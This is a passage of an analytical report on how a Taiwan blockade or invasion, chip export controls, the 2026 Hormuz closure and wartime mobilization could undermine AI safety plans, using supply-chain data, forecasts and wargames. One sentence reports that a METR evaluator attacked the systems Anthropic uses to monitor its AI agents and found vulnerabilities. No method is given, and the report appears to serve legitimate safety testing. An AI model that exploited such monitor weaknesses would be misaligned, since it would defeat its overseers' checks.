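# Geopolitical Shocks and AI Safety Plans: Taiwan, Chip Controls and Wartime Mobilization

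## Safety plans and the chips they depend on

A safety plan is a published account of how an AI developer, a researcher or a government would keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The best-known examples are policies in which companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Researchers have written other plans, usually more speculative, for systems that nobody has built yet. Most plans of both kinds assume that chips will keep arriving, that companies will decide for themselves what to build and publish, and that relations between the United States and China will shift slowly. A shock is a political or military event that changes one of these conditions within days or months, such as a blockade of Taiwan, an abrupt tightening of trade rules on chips or a wartime mobilization of the AI industry.

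Taiwan is the first place to consider because one company there, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the processors that train and run advanced AI.

### What goes into a safety plan

The fullest comparison of company plans is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025 and noted which of nine elements each policy contains.

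Under most of the policies, the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it before release and at intervals, and commits to stronger protection once a model has it. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's policy has two levels. At "High", where a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it needs them while the model is still in development.

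Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copies them has the model. All twelve cover safeguards on use. Nine state conditions for calling off a release, and eight state conditions for halting development altogether. (The count is slightly out of date: in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that METR had read.)

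Alignment research, the attempt to make a model pursue what its developers intend even when nobody is checking, gets less space in these documents. It is not one of METR's nine elements, although Google DeepMind's framework includes thresholds for misalignment. Researchers give it far more space in the plans they write.

All of this work uses resources, most obviously compute, the computing power available to train and run models. A company tests a model by running it, often many times on long tasks, and seven of the twelve policies commit the company to testing hard enough that the result does not understate what the model can do. Alignment researchers train and retrain models to see which methods work. Testing and alignment research use the same chips that serve paying customers and train the next model, so in a shortage someone would have to choose among these uses.

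Safety plans also need people. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer on AI strategy who now works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that safety work now suits people with almost any skill, whereas it once suited mainly theorists and policy specialists. Some of the people have to come from outside the company, which must be free to give them access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

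Safety plans also depend on time. A developer that finds a problem in its model can stop and fix it only if no rival will release an equally powerful but less carefully built model in the meantime. Company policies mostly don't address how much time a developer can count on. The clearest treatment of this question comes from a planning method called nearcasting.

### Nearcasting

In 2022, Karnofsky introduced nearcasting, which means working out strategy on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

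He held the rest of the world fixed to remove most of the unknowns. Many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another, and if the decisive moment may be decades away, a planner can say little beyond generalities. Under his assumption, the planner can picture a particular company that uses known training methods and has about a year left before that moment, and ask what its leaders should do now. That makes the plan concrete enough for other people to criticize.

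Karnofsky's own nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma, borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They would train it on many kinds of task, with people rating what it does. Karnofsky supposes that Magma could delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without a competitor releasing a comparable but less safe one first. Magma can wait either because it is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is. Others have used the same scenario. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a co-written post on the technical side of Magma's problem, also assumes a delay of between six months and two years.

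Karnofsky offered the nearcast as a starting point from which one can ask how the real future is likely to differ. He thought it most useful if transformative AI arrives early, because today's world is then the best guide and there is the least time to improvise. He granted that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in places. He thought his own was probably wrong about speed. If transformative AI is a year away and little else has changed, the transition must be extremely fast, and he doubted it would be quite that fast.

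Assuming a world "otherwise much like today's" seems sensible as a first pass, but the assumption covers a lot. Magma's months of slack depend on chips still being on order, on the government leaving the company alone, and on foreign rivals not speeding up. A government that believed transformative AI was a year away might act in ways that upset any of these conditions.

### One accelerator, from design to data center

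The chips are the easiest of these conditions to trace. One example is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

An AI chip starts as a design in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, attributes most chip design to large American companies, led by Nvidia and followed by AMD and Broadcom. They use specialized design software, and three firms hold 74% of that market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a survey of concentration at each step of the supply chain. Nvidia has no chip factory, or fab, of its own, so it sends the finished design to another company, which for accelerators is nearly always TSMC.

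Inside the fab, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. TSMC combines lithography with hundreds of etching and coating steps to produce wafers of logic chips, which perform calculations. These chips are leading-edge, which means they are made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the market-research firm IDC, puts TSMC's capacity target for one such process, 3-nanometer, at 165,000 wafers a month.

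A logic chip is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. Without this memory, the logic chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, and the largest supplier has about 57% of the market.

Accelerators also need advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to its memory and gets less attention than fabrication. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the logic chip and memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired base, then mounts the assembly on a larger board. TSMC does about 90% of this work, according to the TrendForce estimate that Akimitsu uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield (the fraction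 of units that are usable).

Finished accelerators are mounted on circuit boards, which go into servers and then racks, and much of this assembly also happens in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) counts 150 Taiwanese partners behind Nvidia's new platform, Vera Rubin. AMD's competing system depends on Taiwanese firms such as Wistron and Inventec, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first chip, so a buyer that changes suppliers still depends on Taiwan. The racks go into data centers, a large share of which belong to cloud companies. The three largest cloud companies, all American, hold 63% of the cloud market.

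Akimitsu measures the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and extreme ultraviolet lithography 10,000. The CoWoS figure counts only TSMC's 90% share and leaves out the small remaining suppliers.

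The supply chain also depends on China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips in tiny amounts. In 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu uses gallium to illustrate the threat from such a bottleneck. When an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure, for illustration), doubling its price would add a tenth of a percent to the cost of the chip. Losing the gallium would stop production, whatever anyone was willing to pay. Fabrication and packaging make up much more of an accelerator's cost, so their prices matter more, but buyers cannot work around losing them either.

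### How much of this is in Taiwan

In December 2026 Donald Trump said that TSMC makes almost 100% of the world's chips. *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026), from the partly automated news site News Made Clear, pointed out that other companies also make chips on a large scale, including GlobalFoundries in contract manufacturing and Micron in memory. More careful sources put TSMC's share anywhere from under half to over nine tenths, more because they count different things than because they disagree about the facts.

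Some figures count chips made in Taiwan, and others count chips made by TSMC, which also has factories abroad. The figures for Taiwan use different cutoffs for "advanced" chips. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* uses a cutoff of 10 nanometers, while TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) includes much older processes of 16 and 14 nanometers. The figure in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) covers only companies that make chips purely for others. Zeng's IDC figure also includes companies that make their own non-memory chips, so TSMC's share is smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty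 with commentary, covers only the logic chips inside AI accelerators, which is the narrowest category and the one closest to the subject of this report.

| Share | Of what | Whose | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | Logic chips used in AI chips | TSMC | 2025 | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| about 90% | CoWoS advanced packaging | TSMC | 2025 | Akimitsu |
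| 92% | Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan | 2026 table, 2021 source | Akimitsu |
| 69% | Logic chips below 10 nanometers | Taiwan | 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| 66% | Foundry capacity at 16/14 nanometers and finer | Taiwan | 2024 | TrendForce |
| 75% | Contract chipmaking revenue | TSMC | third quarter 2026 | News Made Clear |
| 72.5% | Pure-play foundry market | TSMC | second quarter 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
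| 44% | Broader "Foundry 2.0" market | TSMC | 2026 forecast | Zeng |

The 92% figure still circulates as current, but Taiwan's share of all leading-edge logic is probably below 90% by now. An April 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, puts the island's share of leading-edge chips at "more than 90 per cent" but doesn't explain how it was measured. Meanwhile, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC.

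The higher figure fits AI accelerators better because of packaging. According to the same Financial Times column, even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan to be packaged. A chip that TSMC makes in Arizona therefore counts as American production but still can't reach customers if nothing can enter or leave Taiwan. No published figure gives Taiwan's share of advanced packaging, but TSMC's 90% is probably a fair approximation as long as American-made chips are sent there for packaging.

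Forecasters expect Taiwan's share to fall as factories open elsewhere. In 2024, TrendForce predicted that it would fall to 55% of advanced capacity by 2027. By December 2025, TrendForce expected it to be about 55% by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The two forecasts may define "advanced" differently, but they don't suggest that Taiwan's share is falling faster than expected.

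### Taiwan's status and the aim of US chip controls

Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, and its official name is the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan but claims it as part of its territory and has not ruled out using force. The United States, like most countries, has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. It sells Taiwan arms but leaves it unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. The dispute did not start over chips. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic gain, and she cites a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop local companies from having their advanced chips made at foreign factories, including TSMC's. In her account, AI has raised the stakes for Washington rather than Beijing.

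Export controls are rules that forbid selling a good or technology abroad or require a license for it. The US uses them to try to keep China and certain other countries from using American computing technology in ways that threaten US security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the newest controls in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents them as closing a gap that let companies rent time in a third country's data center on chips they could not buy. According to the release, the US also wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commerce, so the controls have to distinguish between customers rather than block all sales.

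Such controls are practical because a handful of companies make all the chips in a few factories. Some proposals for international AI safety agreements depend on the same concentration. *How to Catch a GPU* and the draft treaty would both have inspectors track chips from the fab onward. A conflict that destroyed or scattered production could remove this means of oversight as well as the supply of chips.

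### Three conditions that plans treat as continuous

Safety plans commonly rest on a continuity assumption, the premise that three conditions will change only gradually while the plan runs:

1. Chip supply. Accelerators keep coming out of Taiwan at roughly the expected rate, and developers can set some aside for testing and alignment research without starving the rest of their business.
2. Company freedom. Developers can publish their policies, delay a model, admit outside evaluators and choose what their researchers work on, and no government orders them to do otherwise.
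3. Relations between states. The United States and China remain rivals on about the present terms, so that a developer with a lead of some months can spend part of it on caution, and the two governments can still talk about AI.

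## Which shocks are in question and how likely they are

At least seven kinds of event could disrupt chip supply, companies' freedom to act or US–China relations fast enough to count as a shock. The milder ones have happened several times since 2024. The worst have never hit a supplier as important as TSMC, so estimates of their likelihood rely on intelligence reports, military exercises and forecasters' guesses.

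### Seven shocks in order of severity

Severity here means damage to the three conditions, which is not the same as loss of life. The timings are rough.

| Shock | What happens | How fast it arrives | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt trade controls | A government bans or licenses exports of chips, tools or materials | The day the rule takes effect | A signature can undo it |
| War elsewhere | Fighting far from Taiwan cuts off energy or materials | Days, then weeks or months before factories run short | Supply returns when the route reopens, which can take most of a year |
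| Quarantine | China's coast guard inspects ships bound for Taiwan and turns some back | Hours to days | Easily, since the ships can leave without anyone admitting defeat |
| Seizure of outlying islands | Chinese troops take small islands that Taiwan governs | Days | Hardly at all without a fight or a settlement |
| Blockade | Armed force stops ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan | Hours to days, if the forces are already at sea | Possible early on, much harder after the first ship sinks |
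| Invasion | Chinese troops land on the main island | Weeks or months of preparation, which exercises may hide | Wrecked fabs would take years to replace |
| General mobilization | A government turns industry, including AI companies, toward war | Orders within days, effects over months | Slow, because wartime powers and secrecy tend to outlast the emergency |

Trade controls come first because governments often give them up in negotiations. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan and threatened to restrict those to the United States, then agreed to a truce with Washington. The American chip rule of November 2026 is also a shock of this kind.

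To a container ship's crew, a quarantine of Taiwan might look much like a blockade, but Beijing would describe it as law enforcement by its coast guard. In a blockade, the navy and air force would close the shipping routes by force, which is an act of war. China rehearsed both in its December 2025 exercise, Justice Mission 2025. The coast guard formed a line across both entrances to the Taiwan Strait and around the east of the island while the navy practiced closing key ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025). The trade publication warned that such an exercise could become a real operation in minutes because the ships, aircraft and rocket units would already be in place.

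Taiwan also governs several small islands, including Kinmen, a few kilometers from the Chinese coast. If China took Kinmen, no major fab would immediately stop running, and the danger to chip supply would come from bargaining. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seizing islands among the ways China could press for concessions without invading. It suggests that the United States might loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, as part of a settlement.

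A blockade would be worse, since it would stop fuel and materials from reaching the fabs and finished chips from reaching buyers. Mobilization ranks last because it would affect AI companies directly, even those still receiving chips. A government would probably order it in response to one of the other shocks, so the two would happen together.

### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

One of these shocks hit Taiwan in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and Iranian attacks on shipping closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes. The war affected the chip industry through its supplies of gas and helium, even though it wasn't fought over chips or AI.

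Chip fabs need steady power, and Taiwan imports most of its energy. About 35% comes from liquefied natural gas, much of it from the Middle East, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint. Fabs also need helium. Qatar produces 30% of the world's supply and had been selling it to Taiwanese companies more cheaply than anyone else, but its exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

Taiwan got through the first weeks on stockpiles and substitutes. It had at least three months of oil in store. It began starting up coal-fired power plants, 40% of which normally stand idle, and bought coal from Indonesia and Australia. Some companies switched to American helium, which costs more, and one fund manager expected them to pass the extra cost on to customers. Another, Tiffany Hsiao of Matthews Asia, thought Taiwan's chip companies could cope for a short while, possibly through the summer. If they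 had to cut back, she expected them to delay chips for phones and computers before AI products.

Her judgment is an investor's opinion from the spring, not a measurement. But TSMC took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter, which would be hard to explain if its fabs had stood idle for long. So a shortage of inputs may not affect AI developers at all if chipmakers can outbid other buyers for the remaining supply and cut less profitable products first.

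The strait was slow to reopen. A memorandum in June was supposed to pause the fighting and restore shipping, but both sides violated it, and Trump declared it over by early July, according to Frances in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%*, on the cryptocurrency news site Coinspeaker. Mediators were still working on reopening the strait in mid-October, more than seven months after the first strikes (Frances, *US Iran Polymarket Odds*). American envoys met Qatari mediators again in November, but The Rio Times' *Iran Ceasefire Odds Rise to 84.5%* (2026) reported no breakthrough. A plan that allows a few weeks for a distant war to pass would have underestimated how long this one lasted.

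The case is a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan itself. Eyck Freymann, a Hoover Institution fellow and author of a book on deterring a war over Taiwan, told Barron's that a serious crisis in the Taiwan Strait would make Hormuz "look manageable." Taiwan got through the spring because ships could still deliver Australian coal and American helium, and finished chips could leave by the usual routes. A blockade would stop these substitutes as well as the original supplies. The International Energy Agency also released 400 million barrels of oil to reduce the disruption, but no comparable reserve of chips exists.

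The war may also have changed the odds of a crisis over Taiwan. Freymann thought the display of American force had made China more convinced that it should move against Taiwan without military action, but no more inclined to invade. Raymond Kuo, who directs RAND's Taiwan Policy Initiative, worried that troops on the ground in Iran would suggest that Washington had made Asia a lower priority. By October US officials expected a third aircraft carrier and about 9,000 more troops to reach the Middle East.

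### What American intelligence expects

The best-known official judgment comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In its annual threat assessment in March, ODNI (2026) wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 preparing for eventual unification by means short of conflict. It also reported that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and have a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

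Many people in Washington had been treating 2027 as a deadline. In 2021 an American commander in the Pacific gave the warning that became known as the "Davidson Window," and in 2023 CIA director William Burns said that Xi Jinping had told his military to be ready by 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, a note for the Arms Control Association, observed that ODNI's judgment contradicts the common reading of Burns's remark. It doesn't contradict the remark itself, since an army can be ready for a war that its leaders have not decided to fight. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Reuters, 2026). Both the Pentagon and ODNI may be right, because the Pentagon was describing China's capability and ODNI its intent.

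China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment's judgment on 2027 was faulty. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that the unclassified version does not give its reasoning, and that it appeared while Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone toward China. The timing does not show how the analysts reached their view, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

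The National Interest (2026) raised a complaint that matters more for AI plans, which is that the document hedges on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. ODNI makes a firm statement about an invasion in one particular year but gives no comparable judgment on a quarantine or a blockade, either of which could interrupt chip supply without a landing. The firm statement also covers only what is "currently" planned, and leaders can change a plan much faster than they can build a fleet.

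### The exercise of November 2026

In early November, China sent more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels into the western Pacific and the waters around Taiwan without announcing an exercise. The count comes from a senior Taiwanese security official cited anonymously in Reuters' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*. The official said that the force was larger than the one in Justice Mission 2025 and simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities, and that a submarine had fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. China described its carrier's part as routine and directed at no country. About 70 vessels remained by November 13.

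In *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動*, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News summarized an analysis of the ships' positions by two American research institutes, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute. The newspaper's headline described joint action by ships from three regional commands as rare. Four task groups gathered between Taiwan and Guam, where they could block American reinforcements, while at least six coast guard ships and an unknown number of warships surrounded the island. The ships included two of China's three aircraft carriers and at least four of its ten missile cruisers. The institutes read the pattern as a large rehearsal for isolating Taiwan. They thought China might have kept quiet about the deployment to make such operations seem normal and to leave its opponents less time to spot preparations for a real blockade or invasion.

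Justice Mission is weak evidence that war is near. Earlier in December 2025, China had deployed more than 100 ships across East Asia. Reuters' *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia* described that deployment as the largest so far, though one of its sources called it "just routine exercises," and the number of ships close to Taiwan had not risen much. Justice Mission followed at the end of the month. It was the sixth major exercise around Taiwan since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025). None of the six led to war, and treating 100 ships at sea as the start of a blockade would have produced two false alarms in a year.

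The exercise is more informative about warning time. Observers who have learned to ignore large deployments will probably also ignore one that starts a real operation, which will look much the same for the first day or so. The institutes' analysis suggests that China may want this confusion.

### Reasons for calm

China's leaders have reasons to wait. ODNI said they wanted a stable and productive economic relationship with Washington, and cited the truce the two governments had reached in Busan. Trump and Xi met twice in 2026 and planned to meet a third time at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November. In a major speech on Taiwan the week before that summit, Xi called for peaceful reunification and did not mention force.

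American concessions at the summits could make war over Taiwan less likely this year, because Beijing would see progress, but more likely later if Beijing concludes that nobody would come to Taiwan's aid. Barron's reported before the May meeting that Beijing would probably ask Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, instead of only that it "does not support" it. The change would alarm American allies who wonder whether the United States would defend them. A record $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan had also stalled amid Chinese opposition.

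Recent purges in China's military are a reason to worry less about an invasion of Taiwan, but only for a year or two. In October 2025, a participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), a public forecasting project, cited an Institute for the Study of War report that Beijing had purged top generals, including officers with experience focused on Taiwan. The participant put the chance of an attack within six months at 1%. An invasion would be the military's hardest operation, and losing the people who planned it leaves China in a bad position to attempt it soon. But China can promote replacements, and generals who owe their jobs to a purge may be slow to tell Xi that an invasion would fail.

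Taiwan's local elections on November 28 point the other way. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judged that this makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. Another defeat for the opposition Kuomintang, which leans toward China, would weaken Beijing's hope of getting what it wants without force.

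### What the forecasts measure

Forecasting platforms estimate the probability of these events, but their questions differ. Metaculus, which combines probabilities submitted by volunteers, has the strictest wording. As quoted on Manifold, a rival site where people bet with play money, the Metaculus question requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to deploy to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. A quarantine would not count, and on a plain reading neither would a blockade or the capture of Kinmen, both of which Manifold users have asked about.

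The RAND project forecasts a broader question, whether China's military will "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan" within six months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows a consensus probability of 1% for late November 2025 to late May 2026, a period that passed without an attack.

Forecasts over different periods can be compared by converting each to a constant yearly risk. If an event has probability P within T years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2028 at 10%, according to the November 2025 copy of *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). A little over two years remained, so the yearly risk was about 5%.

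| Platform | Event | Chance | Date of value | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | late 2025 | 2% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | 5% |
| Polymarket | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 | 9% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | about 33% | spring 2026 | 10% |
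| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | 12% |

The top and bottom rows are hard to reconcile. A blockade of the main island would count in both, yet one implies six times the yearly risk of the other. Forecasters could believe both if they thought the risk was small at first and much larger later. If it were 2% in the first year, it would have to be nearly 15% in each year after that to match the Metaculus blockade figure. It's at least as likely that the two groups disagree, or that the 90 people who answered the blockade question are a less careful sample than the 886 who answered the one on invasion.

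The markets also have faults. Polymarket uses real money, but Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks Polymarket's prices, recorded only $16,400 of trading in a day and warned against reading much into a price move on so little trading. Anyone who bets against an invasion must also tie up money until the end of 2027 for a small gain, which tends to keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Manifold uses play money, so people have less reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

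Forecasts and expert surveys leave the likelihood of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan uncertain. Sentinel, a forecasting group, put the chance that China would attempt one by 2030 at 43%, but its members' estimates ranged from 20% to 70%. A commenter on Manifold cited surveys by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, in which 63% of experts thought an invasion possible within ten years and only 27% of the American experts thought China could succeed with its present forces. The survey figures are secondhand, and experts who called an invasion "possible" could have meant a 2% chance or a 50% chance.

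A reasonable working estimate for the risk of a blockade or an invasion is 5% a year. This is higher than RAND's 2% and lower than the markets' estimates, which are probably too high. No comparable forecast covers a quarantine, although a quarantine would hurt China less than any other move against the main island and best matches what Freymann and ODNI expect of Beijing.

### Whether war or transformative AI comes first

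These probabilities matter to a safety plan only if the shock arrives while the plan is running. The LessWrong post introduced above observes that most AI forecasts either leave out a war over Taiwan or treat it as a fight about AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, China considers a blockade or an invasion only because the United States has pulled ahead in compute. The post argues that war could easily come sooner and for reasons that predate the AI race, before either government has become "AGI-pilled," meaning convinced that AI as capable as people is close and will decide the balance of power.

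Its case for an early war rests on China's military buildup, its new landing barges, Xi's age (he was 72), and the possibility that Beijing sees the next few years as its best chance before slower growth and an aging population weaken China. At the time, the odds of an invasion on Manifold were 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author, who disclaims expertise on China, thought the 22% figure was a bit high and had bet against it. The argument also relies on some forecasters having moved their dates for superhuman AI into the 2030s, which leaves more years for a war to come first.

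The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan comes first. If the yearly risk of such a shock is p and transformative AI is n years away, the chance that the shock comes first is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 5% yearly risk, that chance is 14% if transformative AI is three years away and 34% if it is eight years away. If the two timelines are equally likely, the overall chance is the average, 24%.

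| Yearly risk | AI in 3 years | AI in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% |
| 12% | 32% | 64% |

People who expect transformative AI very soon can reasonably give the war less weight, as the post says, but a 14% chance of losing the main source of AI chips partway through a plan is still large. For people who expect transformative AI later, how much weight to give the war depends mostly on whose forecast they trust.

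The table covers only the use of force against Taiwan, but milder shocks are far more common. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 and restricted rare earths in 2025. The closing of the Strait of Hormuz and the new American chip rule followed in 2026. At that rate, a three-year plan is likely to face several such shocks.

The calculation also leaves out half of the post's claim, which is that war could come before leaders take AI seriously. War could instead come after they have started to do so but still before transformative AI. The period before leaders take AI seriously may be ending. The title of the November chip rule refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology," which is weak evidence of what a president believes but shows that the idea has at least reached the people who write the regulations.

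### When AI changes the risk of war

The calculations so far have treated the risk of war as unrelated to AI. This is a fair approximation for the causes that specialists usually name, which do not involve AI. According to ODNI, Beijing's decision on whether to use force will depend on the readiness of its military, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. In Asia Society's *The Stakes*, a set of scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, an invasion would probably follow either an outside event, such as a formal declaration of independence, or a judgment by Xi that peaceful unification has become impossible. Disputes with third countries add to the risk. Relations between China and Japan worsened sharply in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a threat to Japan's survival.

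It could still raise the risk. A Chinese government that believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage through AI might decide to cut off the chip supply while it still could. Sabotage could also start a war, and the post mentions a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. If leaders recognized AI's importance during a war that had begun for other reasons, the author expects they would attack fabs and data centers.

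AI could also lower the risk of war. China gets much of its own compute from Taiwan, so it would lose chips in a war just as they became more valuable. If AI has given Washington more at stake in Taiwan, as Sherry Hsiao argues, American intervention becomes more likely, and that is one of the factors ODNI expects Beijing to weigh. This deterrent would weaken as chip production moves out of Taiwan or as China learns to make more of its own chips.

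To see how much the link matters, suppose that the yearly risk is 5% until two years before transformative AI arrives, and that AI affects the risk only in those last two years, when governments can see transformative AI coming.

| Yearly risk in the last two years | AI in 3 years | AI in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halved, to 2.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Unchanged, at 5% | 14% | 34% |
| Doubled, to 10% | 23% | 40% |

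The link between AI rivalry and the risk of war matters proportionally most to people who expect advanced AI soon, because the years of heightened tension make up most of the time they think is left before it arrives. If rivalry doubles the risk of war in those years, their estimate of the chance that war comes before advanced AI rises by more than half. If advanced AI is eight years away, most of the risk comes from the existing dispute over Taiwan, regardless of what happens in the AI industry.

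According to the post, a war over Taiwan would also almost certainly slow AI progress, because everyone would lose chips. A developer that had planned for transformative AI in three years might then have to plan for five or six, and would be exposed to further shocks during the extra years.

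## What losing Taiwan's chip production would do to AI computing power

A war over Taiwan would slow AI by cutting off most new accelerators, while those already in data centers kept working. The effect on compute would be small in the first months and grow for as long as production stayed down. The length of the outage would depend mainly on what happened to the fabs and the people who run them.

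### How production would stop

A fab needs electricity, a steady supply of chemicals and gases, spare parts, and specialists who keep its machines running. A quarantine would threaten supplies of materials and of fuel for electricity, a blockade would cut them off, and an invasion would also endanger the people and the buildings.

China's coast guard could enforce a quarantine of Taiwan without stopping every ship. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes a scenario in which China boards and seizes several vessels, and commercial traffic to Taiwan ceases because ordinary shipping companies will not take the risk. Fuel would run short first. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025) reports that Taiwan can store only limited amounts of the liquefied natural gas that supplies almost half its electricity. Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen think Beijing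 is more likely to restrict this supply through legal, economic and cyber pressure than to impose a sudden blockade.

Finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so a quarantine that covered only ships might let exports continue for a while. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects China to patrol the air as well, and perhaps to make airlines declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. Inspectors could then let food through and hold back accelerators.

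Under a blockade, even a fab with its own generators would run out of chemicals and lose its foreign technicians. TSMC's lithography machines need constant attention, and Yadav and Reason suggest in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that the machines might not run properly for even a day without it. ASML keeps its own engineers near the fabs, but many would probably leave at the first sign of war.

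An invasion would add physical damage. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centers, so Bloomberg Economics thinks even precise strikes might hit fabs. It also expects cyberattacks and cut undersea cables, which could take down the utilities that fabs rely on. Engineers, it notes, may not want to go to work on an island under siege.

### What the blockade wargames found

Cancian's report covers 26 wargames that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran to see how a blockade of Taiwan in 2028 might unfold. China's side had four levels of force: boarding by the coast guard, submarines and mines, open attacks on ships, and a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four, ranging from Taiwanese forces staying close to home to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The organizers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games to see who would have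 the advantage, and let players escalate as they liked in the other five.

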